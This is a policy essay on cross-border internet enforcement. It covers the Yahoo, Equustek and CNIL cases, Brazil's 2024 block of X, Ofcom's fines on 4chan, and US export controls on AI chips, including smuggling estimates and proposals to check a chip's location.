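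In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied that online dealings are like any others that cross borders. People in one country sometimes harm people in another, and the country where the harm occurs has a legitimate interest in preventing it. Courts already applied this effects principle to foreign cartels.

Goldsmith also thought the danger of having to obey every country's law at once was much smaller than it seemed. Countries have limited power to enforce their laws abroad, so most people who publish online have little to fear from a country where they have no presence or property. A government can regulate local access providers, equipment and users to deal with publishers it cannot reach. This will not stop everyone, but Goldsmith argued that a law can work by making what it forbids harder to get.

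Goldsmith and Wu later supported this view with examples. One was HavenCo, a company that offered to store data beyond the reach of the law on an old gun platform in the North Sea, and failed in part because other companies would not cooperate with businesses based there. In another, Australia's High Court let a businessman sue the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* in Australia over an article on a server in New Jersey, because people had downloaded it in Australia. The publisher later settled for AU$580,000 in damages and legal fees.

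The Yahoo case mostly supports Goldsmith. France had a court order and could threaten Yahoo's local subsidiary, and Yahoo stopped most of the auctions without help from an American court. However, Johnson and Post were right to worry about the effect on other countries. The French judge asked for a restriction in France, and Americans lost access to auctions that were legal at home. Something similar had happened in 1995, when German prosecutors threatened the online service CompuServe over pornography. CompuServe could not block the material only in Germany, so it blocked access for customers everywhere.

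The case is also weaker evidence about whether France achieved its real aim than about how Yahoo behaved, because French collectors could look elsewhere. When Knobel's campaign began, the magazine *Paris-Match* counted nearly 500 Nazi items on Yahoo and more than 3,500 on eBay.

### Orders that apply worldwide

The French order covered only users in France, but Yahoo's response also affected users elsewhere. Courts have since had to decide whether they may order worldwide removal.

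The Supreme Court of Canada did so in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

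The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have prevented most of the harm. Google did business in British Columbia, could easily comply and already removed other kinds of unlawful material. The majority thought a conflict with foreign law was only theoretical, and invited Google to return to court if it found one. The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong and that buyers could still find Datalink through other search engines.

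Google went to a federal court in California, where Equustek did not take part, and the court ruled in November 2017 that the Canadian order was unenforceable in the United States. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, and did not need to decide the First Amendment question. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift its order, and in 2018 the judge refused. American law allowed Google to keep showing the websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

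The European Union's top court took a narrower approach in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results for searches of their names. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, wanted Google to do this on every version of its search engine worldwide, and fined it €100,000 for refusing. Google had offered instead to hide the results from people searching from the complainant's country.

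The EU court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people better, and that the EU could in principle pass a law requiring it. But many countries do not recognise this right or balance privacy and access to information differently, and existing law did not show that EU legislators had meant to impose their balance on those countries. Google therefore had to remove the results from its versions for all member states, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions.

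The court's ruling still allows national authorities to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information under their own standards. In this case, however, France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020, finding that no French law authorised such an order.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Datalink's sales harmed Equustek wherever the buyer was, and few countries would defend stealing trade secrets. Countries disagree much more about when a true but embarrassing article should be hard to find.

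### How accurate a location check must be

A website geoblocks users when it refuses service to those who appear to be in a particular country. The technology improved quickly after 2000. Kerr reports that by 2007 the best services could identify a user's country with 99% accuracy, although they had trouble with AOL's customers and a determined user could fool them fairly easily.

Whether such errors matter depends on how much compliance a law needs. France wanted to end an open display of Nazi goods, and a filter that stopped most casual visitors would have achieved much of that. The same filter would be of little use if one person who got past it could do serious damage.

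The 70% estimate was enough to change a large company's conduct because it deprived Yahoo of the defence that compliance was impossible. Yahoo then had to filter its auctions by country, pay penalties or change its rules for everyone, and it changed its rules without ever filtering by country. Goldsmith emphasised in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a newspaper article about the decision, that France had asked only for Yahoo's best efforts, and that small sites with no presence in France could ignore the order. Against sites with no local presence, a government has to act through local companies, as Brazil did when it blocked X, or issue fines that it may never collect, as Britain did with 4chan.

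A location check also cannot establish nationality. The French experts spoke of a "declaration of nationality", but the judge treated it as a statement of where the user was. A French citizen in California, for example, normally has an American IP address. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models therefore depended on knowing users' nationality, which IP addresses do not show.

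## Brazil's block of X and Britain's fines on 4chan

France could threaten Yahoo because Yahoo had a subsidiary there. In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil to escape that kind of pressure, but it gave in after about five weeks. The American message board 4chan never had an office in Britain, and it has refused to pay the fines that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has imposed on it since 2025.

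### How Brazil cut off X

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court was overseeing a criminal inquiry into people suspected of obstructing investigations, including one into an attempted coup. On 7 August 2024 he gave X two hours to block several profiles suspected of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X did not comply, so he fined it R$50,000 (about $8,900) a day. Google and Meta also received orders and blocked the profiles, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024).

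On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, dismissed the staff and withdrew its legal representative, the person a court can serve with orders and hold responsible. Elon Musk, who owns X, accused Moraes of making threats. The Conselho de Comunicação Social, an advisory body to Brazil's Congress, called the closure an abusive attempt to put X beyond the reach of the law.

Moraes responded on 28 August by giving X 24 hours to name a new representative, a duty that EU law now also places on some foreign AI developers. He had reason to expect this to work, because the Supreme Court had suspended the messaging app Telegram in 2022 for having no representative in Brazil, and the suspension ended once Telegram named one, according to Congresso em Foco. X let the deadline pass, and on 30 August Moraes suspended it throughout the country. Under the decision's terms, quoted by Justice Cristiano Zanin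 (2024), the suspension would last until X obeyed all outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative. A panel that included Zanin reviewed the decision and upheld it unanimously on 2 September.

Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that the telecoms regulator, Anatel, had 24 hours to notify phone and internet companies, which then had to act at once. These companies can block a site by refusing to look up its domain name or by dropping traffic to its IP addresses. Users can avoid both methods with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a computer in another country, so the phone or internet company sees only a connection to the VPN. Moraes therefore set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used a VPN to reach X.

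At first Moraes also told Apple and Google to obstruct the X app and remove VPN apps from their stores, according to En Segundos' *Juez ordena suspender la red social X en Brasil* (2024). He suspended this part of the order the same day (Moraes, 2024). The block then depended on Brazil's thousands of network operators.

### Starlink's money and X's return

X had closed its office but still owed fines. To collect them, Moraes froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX. He reasoned that X and Starlink belonged to one economic group under Musk, Correio Braziliense (2024) reported. Starlink objected that it had no part in the case against X, but Zanin rejected its appeal. Starlink then told Anatel informally that it would not block X, according to Fortune (2024).

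Starlink reversed that decision on 3 September. It had far more to lose in Brazil than X did, because it needed a licence from Anatel and had customers and ground stations there. On 13 September the court took about R$18 million from the frozen accounts to pay X's fines and released what was left. Roughly R$11 million of the payment came from Starlink and the rest from X.

X became available again for many Brazilians on 18 September, after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for many sites. The operators' filters did not cover the new addresses. X said the return of access was inadvertent. Brazilian internet providers warned that they could not block those addresses without also blocking banks and other services that used them. Anatel then got Cloudflare to separate X's traffic from the rest. Moraes fined X R$10 million for two days of renewed access,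 and A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024) lists another R$300,000 for leaving the company without a representative.

X then named a representative, blocked the profiles and paid the remaining fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. The fines totalled more than R$28 million (about $5 million), but losing users may have hurt X more. It had about 20 million users in Brazil, and its small rival Bluesky said it gained 2.6 million users within days of the block, about 85% of them Brazilian. New accounts are weak evidence that people had left X for good, but they gave X a reason to comply quickly.

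### What Britain claims over foreign sites

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires sites where users post material to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce that risk and keep children away from pornography. Foreign sites have the same duties if they have "links with the United Kingdom". A site has such links if it has a significant number of British users or treats Britain as a target market. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) also counts a site as linked if people in Britain can use it and its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

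Ofcom says it regulates more than 100,000 companies on this basis, many of them based entirely abroad. It can fine each one up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The internet lawyer Graham Smith writes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that Parliament has also given ministers power to bring AI-generated illegal content within the Act.

Ofcom could easily argue that it had jurisdiction over 4chan, because 4chan told advertisers that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that 7% of its users were British, making them its second-largest national group. In April 2025 Ofcom asked for a copy of 4chan's risk assessment and later for its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate a large fine. 4chan provided neither. The table combines the penalties in Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025)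 with the most that the daily penalties could add.

| Date of decision | Failure | Fixed fine | Maximum in daily penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 October 2025 | Not answering two requests for information | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £30,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £12,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | Nothing in the terms of service on protecting users from illegal content | £20,000 | £6,000 |

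These total £594,000. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied that the site operates only in the United States, where it breaks no law and the First Amendment protects its conduct, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children*. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom asked again in July 2026 for the £520,000 it had imposed in March, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as he had done before.

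### The suit in Washington

In August 2025 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington to stop it from enforcing the Act against them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He held that Ofcom is part of a foreign state, and American courts generally cannot hear suits against foreign states. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reproduces long passages of the opinion, including the judge's remark that the forums were trying to use American courts as a sword rather than a shield.

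American law may still protect 4chan from having to pay the fines. 4chan says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to collect there. Contreras observed that 4chan could then rely on the Constitution and on American courts' reluctance to collect foreign penalties, obstacles that France would also have faced in collecting from Yahoo. He did not rule on either point or say whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

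A month later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) goes too far in treating this as surrender, because Ofcom can still ask an English court to act against companies in Britain. Byrne himself expects that Ofcom may try to block the site, and writes that his client has already accepted this possibility. In mid-November James Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, still described 4chan as ignoring its fines and waiting for Ofcom to apply for a block.

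### Unpaid fines and sites that left

4chan is fairly typical in not paying. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report of Dawes's evidence that, among the others, four sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged.

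Payment of fines is a poor measure of whether sites obey, though. One pornography provider introduced age checks and was still fined £730,000 in September 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). By March 2026, nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Even Byrne, who wants Congress to stop Ofcom, says the regulator has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He can't know that the rest complied fully, but open defiance seems to be rare.

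The largest companies fight Ofcom in England instead. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content, and lost in the High Court on 30 October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). They have staff, revenue and property in Britain, so if one refused to pay a fine, Ofcom could get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize its British assets.

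Campaigners have linked a suicide forum in the United States to more than 130 deaths in Britain. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000 and prepared to seek a court-ordered block. The forum then closed a gap in its geoblock that had let registered British users log in without a VPN. It did not pay the fine, but it was no longer in breach. In July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted its legal routes, because it cannot seek a block over an unpaid fine alone. It also could not get an order that would take effect automatically if the geoblock came down.

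As a result, Ofcom could ask a court to block 4chan, which kept its British users, but not the forum that gave up most of them. It would have to persuade the court that 4chan's breach was serious enough. Before a court can order network operators or app stores to restrict access, the *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires Ofcom to show that action against supporting services, such as payment and advertising companies, has failed or would probably be too weak.

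Griffiths proposes removing some of these limits. Ofcom would like blocks for unpaid fines, pre-emptive orders against sites that might return, and orders that cover copies of a blocked site without another hearing. Some intermediaries have acted without an order. Major search engines removed links to the suicide forum after Ofcom's investigation, and Ofcom has told internet providers that its net neutrality guidance allows them to block suicide material with their content filters.

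### Blocking payments instead of sites

The United States has used payment restrictions for much longer. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 prohibits gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for illegal online bets, and federal rules under it require banks and card companies to have procedures for stopping such payments. Many of the betting sites were in places like Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and Costa Rica, but their American customers paid from American bank accounts.

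The law drove some poker companies out of the American market but not others. PartyGaming, which was based in Gibraltar and ran the largest poker site, took about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day when Congress passed the bill, and it stopped taking American players' money once President Bush signed it. PartyGaming was listed in London and accountable to its shareholders. PokerStars and Full Tilt, which were private companies, stayed and took over much of the business PartyGaming had left.

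The ban on payments drove out the cautious gambling companies, but the others kept serving American players for more than four years, until seizures and criminal charges forced them out. In April 2011 federal prosecutors accused them of disguising gamblers' deposits as payments to invented online shops and of persuading small banks to process the money. The prosecutors charged 11 people, seized the sites' internet addresses and froze dozens of bank accounts. PokerStars stopped serving American players for money, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $731 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

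### How many people go around a block

Congresso em Foco describes influencers in Brazil who had lost their X profiles by court order and were already using VPNs to keep posting. They appeared to be in Serbia or Armenia, where the orders had no effect. Such people are the hardest to stop and the ones Moraes most wanted to silence. Bluesky's growth suggests that many ordinary users preferred to switch networks.

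The best British figures are for age checks rather than blocks. Ofcom counted about 650,000 people a day using VPN apps before the checks on pornography began in July 2025. The number peaked at over 1.4 million in August and fell to around 900,000 by November. According to Ofcom, pornography sites with checks get over 7 million British visitors a day. At its peak, the increase in VPN users was therefore about a tenth of that audience, although some of them had other reasons for using a VPN and Ofcom measured the two groups at different times. A determined teenager can get past the checks, but most visitors seem to have accepted them or gone to sites without them.

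### Who else pays

Brazil's dispute with X started over a handful of profiles, but the resulting block cut off some 20 million people who used the service lawfully. Some civil-liberties groups thought the block was justified. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024) calls it proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed the country's highest court.

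The fine for using a VPN to access X was harder to defend. Brazil's bar association said it would ask the court to review it, according to O Jacaré's *OAB pedirá ao STF revisão de multa para usuário que acessar X* (2024). According to an official opinion sent to the Supreme Court and quoted by Jornal Panorama Minas, the measure was meant to make the company obey, not to obstruct anyone's opinions. But the fine would still have fallen on people who had disobeyed no order about the profiles, and at R$50,000 a day it could have ruined most of them.

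Starlink's owners also had a fair complaint, because SpaceX and X were separate companies with different shareholders, and some of those who paid for X's conduct had no say in it. The court answered that Musk controlled both. This makes sense as a way to pressure Musk, but any foreign investor in Brazil now has to consider what its largest shareholder's other companies might do.

In Britain the burden falls more on small sites. Smith cites a government estimate that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the Act have fewer than ten employees. He argues that providers need to know in advance what the law requires. Critics of the Act complain that it leads sites to remove lawful posts. Ofcom plans to have file-sharing services scan for terrorist material, and Baker expects this to leave many small services choosing between complying, blocking access from Britain and doing what 4chan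 does.

Ofcom replies that companies, wherever they are based, may not sell unsafe toys to British children, and that the Act does not restrict what people in other countries can see. Its conduct in the suicide forum case supports the second claim, since it stopped once any further change would have affected users elsewhere. Some American politicians are unconvinced, and two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in Washington and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

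### Seizing money and switching off access

Google and Meta blocked the Brazilian profiles without the court having to suspend their services or freeze their accounts, probably because they had large businesses in Brazil that the court could reach at any time. X had shown little regard for the rule, and the block probably did more than the seizure to change its conduct. By 13 September the court had collected about R$18 million, which paid the debt, but X still had no representative. It named one a week later, when the main pressure left was the loss of its Brazilian users, along with the risk that a new fine would reach Starlink's money again.

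Britain has had some success with the rule alone. Foreign sites with no known British assets have geoblocked the country or added age checks, perhaps because they want British revenue or because their owners want to avoid a dispute with a government. Against a site that doesn't mind a dispute, Ofcom has so far used only fines, the power that depends most on help from abroad. A court-ordered block would need no such help and would cut off many of 4chan's British readers, but those who arrived by VPN would still face no age checks.

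## US controls on the sale of AI chips

A government that wants to limit access to AI chips needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies, whereas Ofcom has to deal with websites all over the world. For this reason, chips are the most cited physical chokepoint in AI policy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted their sale to China to slow its progress in AI. China has still obtained advanced chips by buying those the rules permit, by smuggling and by making its own.

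### A few companies at each stage

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. It owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's main AI chips, along with most of its rivals'. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and its share of the most advanced chips is even higher.

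TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, which took about two decades to develop. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The US therefore depends on its allies. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export an EUV machine, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. China also has some leverage, because it is one of the few countries that, according to Bernabei and colleagues, dominate the supply of wafers, photomasks and specialised gases for chipmaking.

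### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips that never enter the United States, such as one that TSMC ships from Taiwan to Malaysia. The rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and most chip designers use American software, so the rule can apply even if the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign.

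The version for AI chips applies to every destination. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it formally repealed most of an earlier licensing scheme.

International lawyers may dispute such a broad claim of jurisdiction, but TSMC has good reason to obey. It needs American equipment and spare parts, and its largest customers are American. When the United States applied a similar rule to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

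TSMC also has to know which company it is really making chips for. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Gregory Allen, 2025) reports that TSMC made more than 2 million pieces of silicon that reached Huawei through other companies. Huawei's best AI chip at the time used two pieces, so this could have supplied up to a million chips. That would be more than most estimates of the number of Nvidia chips smuggled in a whole year.

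### Measuring a chip's power

The controls need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of an AI model's computation consists of these steps. Each counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length measures how precisely the chip stores each number.

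Nvidia's H200 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers, a shortcut BIS does not count.

Since 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has generally required a licence if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. This second rule stops companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small, efficient chips instead of a large one.

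### Thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In late 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was only 2,368, but its very fast memory made it well suited to running models.

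In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By August the government had agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Companies had spent three years designing products just below each limit BIS set, and BIS had moved the limit each time. The limits still had some effect because the versions sold to China were worse than the originals, but buyers could partly compensate by using more chips.

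### The headquarters test

A Chinese company could also avoid a rule about destinations by having its subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company operated. Exporters therefore have to investigate who owns a customer as well as where the chips will be delivered.

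In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the headquarters test into the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements, and some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had applied all along. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

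The test is based on ownership, so it covers a Chinese subsidiary but not an independent foreign company that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers. BIS addressed this problem in its November 2026 rule.

### Permission to sell the H200

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications for chips below set limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory.

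| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| *January 2026 limits* | | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, falls just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, is well over it.

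Total exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP since the product first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could receive up to 500,000. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States, so H200s, which come from Taiwan, have to pass through the country on their way to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter. It still presumes that it will refuse licenses for chips sent directly from Taiwan to China.

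The licence also requires the buyer to keep military users out, secure its buildings and screen anyone who rents the chips remotely. A buyer that is a cloud provider must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of such a model, but BIS would find it very hard to prove which chips had trained it.

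The rule also treats the same company differently depending on where it wants the chips. A Chinese company's request for H200s in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but a request from its Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial.

Much depends on the officials who review the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

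### Beijing's turn to say no

Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports.

The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

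Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

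These numbers are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 a chip, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another period or the count is too high. If the count is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal nearly 4% of the AI compute that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips were already in China.

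Congress may now reverse the policy for newer chips. Its leaders plan to add three export-control bills, none yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December.

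### How many chips leak

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on press reports, other public evidence, and assumptions about how much of the trade stays hidden. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling weakens the controls slightly or severely.

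The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. The three months came just after the H20 restrictions and may not be typical.

Court cases give firmer figures for particular schemes, but only for those that investigators found:

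- In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in Texas over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A company and its owner had pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion. The sum appears in Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's article that draws partly on NBC.

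A server with eight advanced chips costs roughly $300,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. If prosecutors can prove the full amount, a single scheme moved almost half as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. This makes the low end of their range look implausible, although the scheme may have run longer than a year.

Most schemes depend on a false statement about who will use the chips or where, and BIS has few people to check these statements. Grunewald and Fist found that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau's budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, around 8% of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

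The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also come under political pressure. Its announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a chip diversion inquiry, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the case.

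### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors could visit fewer sites if chips could prove their location. In the most demanding proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

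A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but only someone who has extracted the key can make it look closer. A quick response is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A late response or none at all proves little, because the owner may have disconnected the chip for ordinary reasons, and an official would still have to follow up.

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on exported AI chips. It is among the bills that may be added to the defence bill. Under the draft, the check could be a location signal, an inspection or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A statement from the company would add little to the assurances that smugglers already give.

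In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 refers to "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for by moving chips in or out. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection about inspections seems right, since operators would find it much harder to prepare for a surprise visit. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so it would miss many of those already abroad.

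Industry disagrees about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. His account is plausible because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from such delays. Three security companies that support the bill have an interest in it because they develop location technology.

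Tracking may also put customers off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied there were any back doors. American encryption vendors had the same trouble with customers in the 1990s.

### China's own chips

Critics say the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was lobbying against the controls and was not counting smuggled chips. But by August 2026, James also described Chinese chips as dominating China's market.

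Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's weaker chips made for China, and later that year Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. The H200 restrictions of 2026 continued this policy. These measures support the view that China wants its own supply whether or not the United States sells to it, although four years of US controls have surely strengthened that wish.

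A company can dominate its home market more easily when it has little competition, and the number of chips it makes still matters. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026, because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire favours the controls, and such forecasts depend on uncertain figures for Chinese factories.

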